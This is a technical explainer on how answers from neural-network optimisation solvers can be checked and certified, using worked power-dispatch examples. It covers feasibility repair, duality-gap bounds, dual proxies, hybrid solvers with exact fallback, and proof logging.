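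A *decision rule* is a formula, fixed in advance, that computes a feasible point from the data of any instance in a stated range. For the two plants, splitting demand equally works for any demand up to 120 MW. Since both outputs change linearly with demand, checking the two ends of the range is enough to prove this. The rule's own plan is expensive, at 3,500 for a demand of 100 MW, but a program can start from the network's plan and move towards the rule's plan only as far as feasibility requires, which takes little computation per answer. However, finding a rule for a large grid requires solving a separate optimisation problem, and a linear rule that works over the whole range may not exist. The guarantee also doesn't hold outside the range. At 130 MW, for example, the equal split requires 65 MW from A, which is more than it can produce.

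### Searching for a feasible point

FSNet starts from the network's output and adjusts it to minimise the sum of the squared constraint violations. The constraints can be equalities or inequalities, convex or not. For example, the plan of 58 MW and 41 MW is 1 MW short. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises both plants' output equally and cuts the shortfall to 60% of its previous value at each step. After 14 steps, the shortfall is below 0.001 MW.

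Nguyen and Donti prove convergence of this kind under three assumptions:

- A feasible point exists.
- The sum of squared violations is smooth, so that its slope does not change too abruptly.
- The slope stays steep enough wherever the sum is above its minimum. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and it means that the search cannot get stuck.

The third assumption can fail when constraints are not convex. For example, the single requirement s³ − 3s + 3 = 0 has a solution near s = −2.10, but a search that starts at s = 2 and takes small steps ends at s = 1, where the left side equals 1 and any small move makes it larger. The first assumption fails for the two plants when demand is 170 MW. The search then ends at 63.33 MW from A and 103.33 MW from B, which exceeds each plant's limit by 3.33 MW and falls 3.33 MW short of demand.

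The experiments use L-BFGS, a faster method than the gradient descent in the proof, with at most 50 iterations. The table gives results for 2,000 convex problems with quadratic constraints, each with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. Violations are summed within each problem, then averaged across problems.

| Method | Equality violation | Inequality violation | Average gap | Time, all at once | Time, one by one |
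|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | 0.0000008 | 0.0015 | reference | 46.6 s | 1,118 s |
| FSNet | 0.00012 | 0.000001 | 0.035% | 0.45 s | 182 s |
| DC3 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.120 | −0.018% | 0.16 s | 79 s |
| Fixed penalty | 0.191 | 0.031 | 0.038% | 0.05 s | 1.7 s |
| Adjusted penalty | 0.179 | 0.028 | 0.274% | 0.05 s | 1.7 s |

FSNet is slower than the other networks but satisfies the constraints as a whole far more accurately. Its inequality violations were even smaller than those of the conventional solver, whose answers are also feasible only within a tolerance. DC3 has a negative gap, which is a warning sign, because its answers violate inequalities to reach a lower objective value on average than the optimum. Much of the networks' speed advantage over conventional solvers again comes from solving many instances at once. When quadratic programs were solved one by one, FSNet took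 180 seconds and OSQP took 140. The networks also ran on a GPU, while the conventional solvers ran on a CPU.

Nguyen and Donti report the size of violations but not how many instances fail a given tolerance. FSNet's worst total equality violation in this test was 0.0015. That instance could pass or fail a limit of 0.001 per constraint, depending on how the total is spread over the 50 equalities. Elsewhere in their results, a few printed maximum violations are smaller than the corresponding averages, which is impossible, so anyone who relies on the maxima should rerun the published code.

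Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on larger problems, with 1,000 variables, 500 equalities, 500 inequalities and a non-convex objective. Πnet met their thresholds for violation and gap on the vast majority of instances. A batch of 1,024 took Πnet 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.025 seconds for DC3 and almost three hours for the conventional solver IPOPT. They called DC3's violations and gaps on these problems "unacceptably large for any meaningful application", even after retuning DC3 to stop training from diverging. On a small control problem, all 1,000 of Πnet's test answers were feasible within 0.001.

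Conventional solvers are still hard to beat for speed on small convex problems. OSQP took 1.9 milliseconds to solve a single quadratic program with 100 variables, or 0.6 milliseconds when it could reuse earlier calculations, while Πnet took 5.5 milliseconds.

### Discrete choices

Discrete problems need techniques other than these methods, because a valid answer cannot include fractional choices, such as sending half a vehicle to a customer. Networks that build a route one stop at a time usually apply a *mask*, which gives forbidden choices a probability of zero. A mask can rule out customers already served and parcels that no longer fit. It can enforce any rule that a program can test on a partial answer, but this requires one test per possible choice.

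The mask guarantees a feasible final answer only if every partial answer it allows can be completed. Suppose two vans can each carry 10 kg, and the parcels weigh 6, 5, 5 and 4 kg. If the network loads a 5 kg parcel and the 4 kg parcel into the first van, it breaks no rule, but the remaining 6 kg and 5 kg parcels do not both fit into the second. Loading the 6 kg and 4 kg parcels into one van and both 5 kg parcels into the other would be feasible. If vans could return to the depot for more parcels, the remaining parcels could still be delivered after the first loading.

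*Rounding* instead converts a network's fractional output into a discrete answer. Rafiey, Xu and Karalias (2026), in *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank–Wolfe*, approximate the output by a weighted average of feasible answers and pick the best of them. Suppose a firm must open exactly two of four warehouses, and a network scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The method first chooses the two highest-scoring warehouses, 1 and 2. It then chooses 3 and 4, the pair that best corrects the difference between the first choice and the scores. The next correction gives 1 and 3. The three pairs end up with weights of about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.29 in the average.

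If these pairs cost 10, 16 and 9, their weighted average cost is about 10.9, and the method returns the pair that costs 9. The answer is guaranteed to be feasible and no worse than the weighted average, but a pair the method never evaluated, such as 2 and 3, might cost only 7.

The amount of computation depends on an *oracle*, a routine that finds the feasible answer with the highest total score. Rafiey and colleagues call it once per candidate. For choosing a fixed number of warehouses, the oracle only sorts the scores. For tours with a score on each link, it would have to solve a travelling-salesman problem, so a practical version has to use an approximate oracle, which the method allows. *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints* (Karalias, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar guarantee earlier, but required the network's output to be a weighted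 average of feasible answers from the start. Ensuring that requires a separate construction for each type of constraint.

### How feasibility claims can mislead

**A guarantee may hold only in the limit.** In *A faster problem-solving tool that guarantees feasibility*, Zewe (2025) reports for MIT that FSNet cut solving times "while respecting all problem constraints". The theorem behind FSNet guarantees that violations shrink towards zero if its assumptions hold, but the program stops when the violations are small or when it reaches the iteration limit. In the two-plant example, a limit of five steps would leave a shortfall of 0.08 MW. Grontas and colleagues describe Πnet's output as always feasible by design, then explain that a finite number of iterations ensures only that the equality constraints hold. The small violations in both sets of experiments are good evidence about those problems,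 but a new instance still needs its own check.

**A model may let a plan violate a constraint at a price.** In Van Hentenryck's dispatch model, as in the models of US system operators, a line may carry more than its limit, but the excess, called a *slack variable*, adds a high charge to the plan's cost. The plan counts as feasible however large the excess is. Suppose plant B's power flows through a line with a limit of 40 MW and the price of excess is 1,500 per MWh. The repaired plan overloads the line by 1.97 MW, which adds about 2,951 to its cost, but it still counts as feasible. A check should list such excesses separately, in megawatts.

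**Errors may cancel.** Suppose two towns each have a power plant, the first town needs 60 MW and the second 40 MW, and the line between them can carry at most 5 MW. If each plant produces 50 MW, total supply matches total demand, but the first town is still 5 MW short even with the line fully loaded. The program therefore has to check the balance at every location. It should also take the absolute value of each error before averaging over instances, because otherwise a surplus of 3 MW in one hour would cancel a shortage of 3 MW in the next.

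A constraint check tests only whether one answer meets the stated constraints. If those constraints approximate the physics, a plan can pass and still overload a real power line. For AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF), researchers have proved limits on violations that hold for every input in a range, but this takes a different kind of calculation.

**A feasible answer may be a poor one.** Nguyen and Donti trained some versions of FSNet without letting the network learn from the effect of the feasibility-seeking step. The answers were just as feasible, but the average optimality gap rose from about 0.03% to 37% on problems with quadratic constraints, and from about 0.16% to 181% on those with cone-shaped constraints.

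## Bounding how far a single answer is from the optimum

The repaired plan for the two plants costs 3,259.02, which is 1.84% more than the optimum of 3,200. A user of a neural solver normally doesn't know the optimum, so they need a lower bound on it to limit how far the plan can be from optimal. Prices on the constraints give such a bound, and a network can predict these prices as quickly as it predicts a plan.

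### Any price gives a bound

The earlier proof that 3,200 is optimal used a price of 50 on demand and a price of 30 on A's limit. No other prices give a higher bound, but the argument works with others too. Let λ be any price per MWh of demand, and let a and b be the outputs of the two plants. Every feasible plan has a + b = 100, so adding λ(100 − a − b) to its cost adds zero, and

20a + 50b = 100λ + (20 − λ)a + (50 − λ)b.

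If λ is above 20, the term (20 − λ)a is negative or zero, but A produces at most 60 MW, so the term is at least −60(λ − 20). If λ is 20 or less, the term is at least zero. The same reasoning applies to B and its limit of 100 MW. Every feasible plan therefore costs at least

100λ − 60·max(0, λ − 20) − 100·max(0, λ − 50).

In economic terms, an operator who buys all the power at price λ pays 100λ, and the formula's two subtracted terms are the largest profits that A and B could make at that price. The payment minus their actual profits equals the cost of generation, so the payment minus their largest possible profits cannot exceed that cost.

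The general argument for linear programs takes one line. Write the problem as

minimise cᵀy subject to Gy ≥ h,

where y is the decision, c lists the costs, and each row of Gy ≥ h is one constraint. Let z be a list of prices, one per constraint, with no price negative and with Gᵀz = c. Then for every feasible y,

hᵀz ≤ (Gy)ᵀz = yᵀ(Gᵀz) = cᵀy.

The first step holds because Gy is at least h in every row and no price is negative. The last step holds because the prices add up to the costs. So hᵀz, which can be computed from the data and the prices, is a lower bound on the cost of every feasible decision. This result is called *weak duality*. The proof uses only the two conditions on z, so any prices that meet them give a valid bound, whether they come from an exact solver, a network or random guessing.

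The *duality gap* is the cost of a feasible answer minus a lower bound obtained in this way. For the repaired plan, three different prices give three different gaps:

| Price λ | Lower bound | Duality gap | Gap as a share of the bound | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,200 | 59.02 | 1.84% | Yes |
| 49 | 3,160 | 99.02 | 3.13% | No |
| 30 | 2,400 | 859.02 | 35.8% | No |

The plan is the same in every row, so a failed certificate doesn't show that an answer is bad. The price may have caused the failure. At λ = 49, the plan accounts for 59.02 of the gap and the price for the other 40, but the user sees only the total. For this plan to pass at 2%, the price must be between about 49.88 and 50.08. A better plan can pass with a worse price. The optimal plan would pass even at λ = 49, with a gap of 1.27%.

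The percentages divide by the lower bound because the user does not know the optimum. Since the bound is never larger than the optimum, this can overstate the true gap but never understate it, provided the bound is positive. A price of −1 gives a bound of −100 and a "gap" of −3,359%, which a program that checks only whether the gap is below 2% would accept. The program should reject any bound that is zero or negative, and it should compute the bound from the operator's original data, as with the constraint check.

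The same formula can show that an instance has no solution. With a demand of 170 MW, the first term becomes 170λ, and λ = 60 gives a lower bound of 10,200 − 2,400 − 1,000 = 6,800. But running both plants at full output costs only 6,200, so no plan within their limits can meet the demand.

### Networks that predict prices

A *dual proxy* is an optimisation proxy that outputs prices instead of a plan. Prices have constraints too, and the network's raw output can violate them, just as a raw plan can violate its own. In the two-plant example, the price on demand minus the price on a plant's limit must not exceed that plant's cost. Suppose a network predicts 50 for demand and 29.5 for A's limit. The difference is 20.5, slightly more than A's cost of 20. The usual calculation then gives 100 × 50 − 60 × 29.5 = 3,230, which is higher than the true optimum and so is not a lower bound. The repaired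 plan would appear to have a gap of 0.90%, half the true figure.

*Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2024) avoids this with a *completion step*. The network predicts only some of the prices, and a formula computes the rest so that all the conditions hold. In the example, the network predicts λ, and the formula sets the price on each plant's limit to the amount by which λ exceeds the plant's cost, or to zero if λ does not exceed it. For λ = 49, this gives 29 for A and 0 for B.

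The formula is just as short for larger linear programs in which every variable has a lower and an upper limit. If z now stands for the predicted prices on the other constraints, c − Gᵀz is the part of each variable's cost that those prices leave over. A positive remainder becomes the price on the variable's lower limit, and the size of a negative remainder becomes the price on its upper limit. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck prove that no other choice of prices on the limits would give a higher bound.

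They also prove that a completion exists for a much wider class of convex problems, under mild conditions. The user has to identify a set of constraints that keeps the problem bounded, such as the plants' limits, but doesn't have to write out the dual problem. Physical quantities nearly always have limits. If some variables have none, the user can add artificial limits large enough not to exclude the optimum, but large limits can make the bound very sensitive to errors. If B's limit were 10,000 MW instead of 100, for example, a price of 51 would give a bound of −6,760 instead of 3,140.

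Training a dual proxy needs no solved examples. The training program generates instances and adjusts the network to raise the average lower bound. Every completed set of prices gives a valid bound, so training can't push the bound above the optimum.

Tanneau and Van Hentenryck measured how far the predicted bounds fell short of the true optimum on two families of problems. For linear relaxations of knapsack problems with 100 to 500 items and 5 to 30 capacity limits, the average shortfall was between 0.07% and 1.93%, depending on the size, and the worst on any instance was 3.31%. For production planning problems with curved costs, the average was at most 1.03%, but the worst was 21.68%. Predicting all the bounds in the test set for the largest knapsack problems took 14 milliseconds on one GPU, while Gurobi took 40 seconds on one processor core to solve the same instances.

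Tanneau and Van Hentenryck also applied DC3, which corrects a network's output with gradient steps, to the dual problem. Its average error was at least 19% in every test. On the production problems, its prices often violated the dual constraints and so did not give valid bounds. More tuning might have helped DC3, as they acknowledge, but tuning alone would not guarantee valid bounds as the completion step does.

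For DC-OPF on three grids with up to 6,470 buses, Van Hentenryck reports average shortfalls between 0.23% and 0.50%, and largest shortfalls between 7% and 14%. On the grid with 2,869 buses, one instance in a hundred had a shortfall of at least 3.73%, and would fail a 2% test even with an optimal plan. A program can sometimes get such an answer to pass by improving the prices with a few steps of a conventional algorithm, and Tanneau and Van Hentenryck suggest starting such an algorithm from the predicted prices. A statistical correction can also narrow the reported gap, but the gap then holds only with some probability instead of being proven.

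### The hybrid solver

Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, combine a network for plans with a network for prices. For each instance, their program takes four steps:

1. It predicts a plan and repairs it with the proportional-response calculation.
2. It predicts a price for total demand and one for each line, then completes the prices.
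3. It computes the duality gap and divides it by the lower bound.
4. It returns the plan if the result is within the user's tolerance, and otherwise calls an exact solver.

With a tolerance of 2%, every answer is then within 2% of the optimum, however badly the networks perform. If demand follows a pattern that was not in the training data, more answers will probably fail the test and go to the exact solver. The user then waits longer, but the answers are no worse unless there is a deadline. The guarantee assumes that every instance has a feasible plan.

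Klamkin and colleagues train the two networks together to reduce the average duality gap. The gap is the plan's cost minus the bound, so the first network affects only the cost and the second only the bound. Each network is therefore adjusted exactly as it would be if the two were trained separately. Training them together is still useful because the gap gives an upper limit on how far the pair is from the optimum, without anyone solving an instance. The gap determines when the training program takes smaller steps and which version of the networks it keeps. The program also generates 20,480 new instances in each of 5,000 rounds, about 102 million in total, without solving any of them.

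A second form of training accounts for the user's tolerance. With a target of 1%, it counts only the part of each gap above 1%, so an instance with a gap of 3.13% contributes 2.13 percentage points and one with a gap of 0.8% contributes nothing. The training therefore concentrates on instances that would otherwise go to the exact solver.

The tests used three grids based on the European transmission system, with 1,354, 2,869 and 9,241 buses. For each grid, Klamkin and colleagues generated 240,000 new instances, the number of dispatches in a simulation of 10,000 24-hour scenarios. Demand varied across the instances and was very high in some. The networks ran on one Nvidia H200 GPU, and training took between 28 and 70 minutes.

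The exact solver was HiGHS, an open-source program. Klamkin and colleagues sped up this baseline by leaving out the line limits at first and adding only those that the solution broke, which made it about 250 times faster than a standard formulation on the largest grid. They timed each instance separately and calculated how long the batch would take if 24 processors shared the work perfectly. They left out HiGHS's setup time for each problem but included the time to move the networks' data to and from the GPU. These choices favour HiGHS, although a commercial solver might have been faster.

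The table shows how many times faster the hybrid solver was than HiGHS, averaged over several training runs.

| Grid | Training counts | Tolerance 0.5% | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | Whole gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 buses | Gap above 1% | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 buses | Whole gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 buses | Gap above 1% | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
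| 9,241 buses | Whole gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 buses | Gap above 1% | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

Training for a 1% target helped at tolerances of 1% and 2% but hurt at 0.5%. On the smallest grid, it removed almost all of the advantage at 0.5%. A user should therefore choose the tolerance before training, and may have to retrain the networks to tighten it later. Results can also vary considerably between training runs. The figure of 589 for the smallest grid has a reported spread of about 200 either way.

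### Why the fallback rate matters so much

Let r be the time the networks take for a batch, divided by the time the exact solver would take. Let p be the *fallback rate*, the share of instances that go to the exact solver. The networks run on every instance, and the solver then runs on the share p, so the hybrid solver needs a fraction r + p of the original time. This gives

speed-up ≈ 1 / (r + p).

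On the 9,241-bus grid, the networks took 0.64 seconds and HiGHS took 711.2 seconds, so r is about 0.0009. If no instance went to HiGHS, the hybrid solver would be about 1,100 times faster than HiGHS alone. The speed-up falls to about 530 times at a fallback rate of 0.1%, 92 times at 1%, and 20 times at 5%. At 5%, doubling the speed of the networks would raise the speed-up only from 19.6 to 19.8. Finding better prices for the instances that fail would help far more.

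Klamkin and colleagues do not report fallback rates, but the formula gives rough estimates. A speed-up of 925 on the largest grid at a 1% tolerance corresponds to a rate of about 0.02%, or about 40 of the 240,000 instances. A speed-up of 1.9 on the smallest grid means about half the instances went to HiGHS. These estimates assume that HiGHS takes about as long on the instances that fail as on the others. If it takes longer on them, the actual rates were lower.

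As with other proxies, the speed-ups matter only for large batches. HiGHS took 711.2 seconds on 24 processors, or about 0.07 seconds of processor time per instance, so there is little time to save on a single dispatch. Another approach gives the network's prediction to an exact solver as a starting point, so every answer keeps the solver's usual guarantee. Klamkin and colleagues cite speed-ups of 2 to 25 times for this approach, which are limited because the solver still has to run on every instance.

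### Overloads within the tolerance

Klamkin and colleagues let line flows exceed their limits for a penalty added to the cost, as do the US operators whose models the previous section described. An answer can therefore overload some lines and still be within a given tolerance of the optimal cost.

The amount of room depends on the price, which the paper gives as 150,000 without a unit. This is equivalent to 1,500 per MWh if the model measures power in multiples of 100 MW, as grid software often does, or 150,000 per MWh if it measures power in megawatts.

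The 9,241-bus grid has a reference demand of about 312 GW, according to Van Hentenryck. At an assumed average cost of 30 per MWh, an hour's generation costs about 9.4 million. A tolerance of 2% allows about 187,000 on top of that. If the lower bound equals the cost of generation, the tolerance could hide these overloads:

| Price of overload | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 per MWh | 62 MW | 125 MW |
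| 150,000 per MWh | 0.6 MW | 1.2 MW |

All of the overload could fall on one line. A few megawatts may not matter on a large line, but 125 MW could. The overload could be even larger if it let the operator use cheaper plants, because the savings would offset part of the charge. A user who cares about the lines should therefore also limit overloads in megawatts and send any plan that exceeds the limit to the fallback, even if its duality gap is small. If the exact solver's plan has the same overload, the cause is the price in the model or the state of the grid, and the operator has to decide what to do.

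### Where better predictions stop helping

With the best prices, the lower bound equals the optimum in linear programs and in many other convex problems, but it generally falls below the optimum when there are on/off decisions. In the earlier example where plant B had to be either off or running at 50 MW or more, the cheapest plan cost 3,500, but the relaxation's lower bound stayed at 3,200.

Even the optimal plan, with the best possible price, then has a certified gap of 300 / 3,200, or 9.4%. At a tolerance of 2%, the hybrid solver would reject every plan for this instance and call the exact solver each time, so it would be slightly slower than the exact solver alone because it would also run the networks. More training cannot change this, because the difference of 300 comes from the relaxation. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck name discrete decisions and general nonconvex constraints as the main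 theoretical limits of their method. They note that it can still bound a convex relaxation of such problems, which exact methods often rely on.

**AC-OPF.** The flow of power along a line depends on the voltages vᵢ and vⱼ at its ends and on the difference δ between their phase angles. It is a sum of fixed multiples of vᵢ², vⱼ², vᵢvⱼ cos δ and vᵢvⱼ sin δ. Replacing these four products with new variables wᵢ, wⱼ, t and u makes the flow linear, but the new variables must satisfy

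t² + u² = wᵢwⱼ,

because cos² δ + sin² δ = 1. This equation is not convex. As *Learning Optimal Power Flow Value Functions with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) explains, a relaxation proposed by Jabr replaces the equals sign with ≤, which makes the constraint convex. With both voltages equal to 1, for example, the relaxation accepts t = 0.9 and u = 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.82 instead of 1, so no angle could produce them.

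The relaxation's lowest cost is a lower bound on the cost of AC-OPF. Researchers built the first dual proxies for this relaxation, and Van Hentenryck reports that their prices are close to the best possible for the relaxation. But if the relaxation's optimum is 3% below the true AC optimum, even a perfect AC plan has a certified gap of about 3.1%. This difference varies with the grid and its operating conditions, so a user should measure it on typical instances before choosing a tolerance. Researchers are still trying to improve the convex formulation, for example in *Activate the Dual Cones* (2026).

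The convex problem must be a relaxation of the real one. Van Hentenryck's general recipe is to find a conic approximation of the problem, derive its dual and train a dual proxy, but if the approximation excludes some plans that the real problem allows, its optimum may be too high to serve as a lower bound. DC-OPF, for instance, simplifies the physics without guaranteeing that its optimum costs no more than the AC optimum.

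A lower bound also shows only that the true value is at least a certain size. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) uses the same relaxation to study how much demand an operator would have to disconnect. If the relaxation requires 5 MW of disconnections, the real grid requires at least 5 MW but may require more, so the bound cannot show that a plan is safe. The paper therefore also solves the problem with the full AC equations.

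The Max-Cut problem is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Because this is a maximisation problem, the certificate is an upper bound on the number of links between the groups. In *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023) developed OptGNN, a graph neural network whose output yields both a division and a certificate.

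OptGNN gives each node a vector of length 1, and training pushes the vectors of linked nodes to point in opposite directions. The program then splits the nodes into two groups with a random plane through the origin. It repeats this many times and keeps the best split. For the certificate, it estimates a dual variable for each node from the sum of its neighbours' vectors.

As with the power plants, any prices give a valid bound. Consider a matrix with a row and a column for each node, in which linked pairs have the entry 1, unlinked pairs have 0, and the node prices are on the diagonal. If the graph has m links and n nodes, and e is the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, no division can have more links between its groups than

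m/2 + (sum of the prices)/4 − n·e/4.

For three nodes that are all linked to each other, equal Lagrange multipliers give a bound of 2.25. Multipliers of 1, 0 and 0 give 2.5, which is looser but still correct. The best division has two links between the groups, and since the number of links is whole, the bound of 2.25 proves that two is optimal. For ten separate triangles, however, the best division has 20 links between the groups and the best bound is 22.5. Rounding down to 22 still leaves a gap of two links, which no choice of multipliers can remove.

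The best prices give the same bound as a semidefinite program, a standard relaxation of Max-Cut that gives each node a vector instead of a group. Yau and colleagues compared OptGNN's certificates with that bound on random graphs of 100 nodes. OptGNN's were looser by about 20 links, but took 0.02 seconds instead of 0.5. That difference is either 2% or 4% of the links, because the paper gives the number of links as 1,000 in one place but states a density elsewhere that implies about 500. The 0.5 seconds is for CVXPY, a general-purpose tool, and a specialised solver might narrow the difference in speed.

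Another relaxation may give a tighter bound for a particular graph, but there is probably a limit to what quick methods can guarantee for all graphs. Yau and colleagues cite a result based on the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved claim in complexity theory. If the conjecture is true, no quick algorithm can guarantee a better approximation ratio for Max-Cut and related problems than semidefinite relaxations do. Closing the remaining gap on a particular instance generally requires splitting the problem into cases.

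## Obtaining a proof from an exact solver guided by a network

When the multipliers on the constraints do not give a tight enough bound, the user can pass the network's output to an exact solver as guidance. This output may be a starting solution or a suggestion of which binary variable to branch on next. The solver still produces the answer and the proof, and the network affects only how long the search takes. A network can also fix some of the variables, but then the proof may cover only the problem with those variables fixed.

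### Branch and bound with good and bad advice

This example adds a third plant, C, to the version of the two-plant example in which plant B is either off or produces between 50 and 100 MW. Plant C costs 70 per MWh and is either off or produces between 20 and 40 MW. Plant A still costs 20 per MWh and produces up to 60 MW, B still costs 50 per MWh, and demand is still 100 MW.

*Branch and bound*, the standard method of exact solvers, starts with a relaxation in which B and C may be "partly on". The cheapest relaxed plan takes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B and costs 3,200. That is a lower bound, but B can't really produce 40 MW, so the solver picks an on/off decision and splits the problem in two. Suppose it picks B:

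- With B off, the cheapest plan is 60 MW from A and 40 MW from C, at 4,000.
- With B on, the cheapest plan is 50 MW each from A and B, at 3,500.

Both plans obey the real rules, and every possible plan falls into one of the two cases, so 3,500 is optimal. The solver has solved three relaxations.

Now suppose the network guides the solver badly and it splits on C first. With C off, the relaxation still costs 3,200 and still sets B to an impossible 40 MW. With C on, it costs 3,600 and sets B to an impossible 20 MW. If the solver hasn't found a feasible plan yet and explores the "C on" half first, it has to split both halves again on B. It then solves seven relaxations in total and returns the same plan at 3,500.

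A good starting plan would have saved some of that work. If the network had proposed 50 MW each from A and B, the solver could have discarded the "C on" half as soon as its relaxation came out at 3,600, because no plan in that half can cost less. It would then have needed only five relaxations. A bad starting plan does no harm beyond the time spent on it. The solver checks the plan against the constraints and ignores it if it is infeasible. A feasible but expensive plan helps little.

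This works because the solver discards a case only when it has a real plan and a proved bound. A network's estimate must not replace either one. If the network predicted an optimal cost of 3,400 without a plan, and the solver discarded everything above that figure, no plan would remain and the solver might report the problem as infeasible. If the network predicted that every plan with B on costs at least 4,200, and the solver used that figure as a proved bound, it would return the 4,000 plan as optimal even if a plan with B on cost less.

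On large problems, the choice of where to split greatly affects the size of the search. Strong branching tries many possible splits and picks the one that raises the lower bound most. This usually keeps the search small, but the trials are slow, so researchers have trained networks to imitate its choices. Such a network helps only if it saves more time than it takes to run. If the solver has a deadline, poor choices by the network can leave the user with a worse plan, though the gap the solver reports remains valid.

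*Combinatorial Optimization and Reasoning* (2021) described graph networks both as solvers and as aids to exact solvers. In *Beyond Neural Solvers*, Ibrahim, Ahmed and Daadaa (2026) see the field moving from networks that work alone towards networks combined with exact solvers.

### When advice removes part of the problem

Suppose the network fixes C as on and the solver cannot undo this. The solver turns B off, finds the plan with 60 MW from A and 40 MW from C, proves that no plan with C on costs less than 4,000, and reports "optimal". The proof is correct, but the plan costs 14% more than the true optimum. If the network fixed both B and C as off, the solver would report "infeasible", which is true only of the restricted problem.

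Li, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Neural Tractability via Structure*, deliberately use this arrangement for graph problems, such as choosing as many nodes as possible with no two linked. They take a complete, valid answer from any network, keep its decisions on some of the nodes, and optimise the rest exactly. Because the kept decisions come from a valid answer, there is always at least one valid way to complete them.

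Some methods keep the network's decisions only on a set of nodes whose removal leaves a graph close to a tree. A program can then work through the remaining graph in small overlapping groups of nodes, storing the best partial answer for each combination of choices in a group. If no group has more than 11 undecided nodes, the program stores at most 2,048 partial answers per group, however large the graph is. Leaving more nodes undecided makes the answer depend less on the network, but each extra node in a group can double the work.

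Li and colleagues prove that the result is the best answer compatible with the kept decisions, and never worse than the network's own answer. It is the true optimum only if some optimal answer contains all the kept decisions. In their experiments on small, sparse random graphs, a GFlowNet network chose 286.46 nodes on average, and exact completion raised this to 286.55. KaMIS, a conventional heuristic made for this problem, found 299.97 in ten minutes. The completed answers were therefore at least 13 nodes short of the optimum on average, even though each had a correct proof that no better answer was compatible with the kept decisions.

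Improving the network's choices helped more than completing them with an exact solver. One variant draws several answers from the network and fixes only the nodes that most of them choose. Another repeatedly withdraws some of the choices at random and has the network choose again. When Li and colleagues took the best of 20 answers for each graph, the second variant raised the average from 290.55 to 293.90, while exact completion alone raised it only to 290.63.

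To get a guarantee for the whole problem, a user can compare the restricted answer with a lower bound for the unrestricted problem. In the plant example, the original relaxation gives a lower bound of 3,200, so the 4,000 plan has a certified gap of 25%. The user can also give the solver that plan as a starting point with nothing fixed, and the solver will then find the 3,500 plan.

### Wrong answers from exact solvers

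All of this assumes that the exact solver's results are correct. Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each number to about 16 digits, so they need tolerances just as a constraint check does. By default, Gurobi treats a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. Suppose a model limits a plant's output to 1,000,000 × u MW, where u is 1 if the plant is on and 0 if it is off. With u = 0.00001, Gurobi can count the plant as off while the constraint allows it to produce 10 MW. A modeller can avoid this by replacing 1,000,000 with the plant's real capacity.

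Solvers also apply a tolerance when they report a solution as optimal. By default, Gurobi stops when the relative gap falls below 0.01%, or 1,000 on a cost of 10 million. Near such tolerances, exact arithmetic can lead to a conclusion that disagrees with the status an ordinary solver reports. *RPX* (2026), a system that certifies rewritten versions of integer programs, has this limitation.

Some wrong answers are off by more than the solver's documented tolerance. Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, studied a method that alternates between two programs. The first finds constraints that every solution must satisfy. The second minimises the objective subject to the constraints collected so far, and this minimum is a lower bound for the full problem. If the second program returns too high a value,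 the method can stop too early and report a suboptimal answer as optimal. With Gurobi as the second program, they recorded nine false claims of optimality, on four instances.

Exact rational arithmetic removes the rounding by storing a number such as 1/3 as a fraction. An exact rational solver can still use fast, rounded calculations for guidance, much as it would use a network, provided it confirms every bound safely. This confirmation takes time, and Ihalainen and colleagues cite a slowdown of 8.1 times for a leading exact solver compared with its floating-point version. Exact arithmetic also does not protect against programming errors, and in their own tests the exact version of SCIP, an open solver, gave four wrong results.

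### Proof logging

According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, it is currently impossible to formally verify a program as complex as SCIP. *Proof logging* avoids the need for this by having the solver record a justification for each bound, which a much simpler program then checks. The check does not rely on the network that chose the splits, because every case still needs its own proof.

For integer programs, SCIP writes certificates in a format called VIPR. As *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) explains, a VIPR certificate lists the original constraints, then each derived constraint with the reason why it holds. One permitted reason is that the new constraint is a weighted sum of earlier ones. For the three plants, with outputs a, b and c, such sums give:

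- With B off, the cost equals 70(a + b + c) − 50a − 20b, which is at least 7,000 − 3,000 = 4,000.
- With B on, the cost equals 20(a + b + c) + 30b + 50c, which is at least 2,000 + 1,500 = 3,500.

Another rule combines the two cases into the statement that every plan costs at least 3,500. VIPR also allows rounding. For example, if n identical plants of 40 MW must supply 100 MW, then n is at least 2.5, and since n is a whole number, it must be at least 3.

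DRAT is a widely used proof format for logical formulas. Each step adds a condition. For the simplest kind of step, the checker assumes the condition is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. The earlier two-colour puzzle on the numbers 1 to 5 needs only two steps. The first adds "1 is not red", because making 1 red forces every other colour and leads to a contradiction. The second shows that making 1 blue leads to the same contradiction with the colours swapped, so no colouring exists. The solver can also delete conditions it no longer needs, which keeps checking manageable.

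VeriPB covers *pseudo-Boolean* problems, in which every variable is 0 or 1 and the constraints are linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients. It can add inequalities together, which often makes counting arguments much shorter than in pure logic. It can also fill in details that the solver left out and pass the expanded proof to CakePB, a formally verified checker. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) uses both to check answers from solvers that a program builds automatically. If one of these solvers reports that a formula has no solution, the answer counts only after both checkers have accepted the proof.

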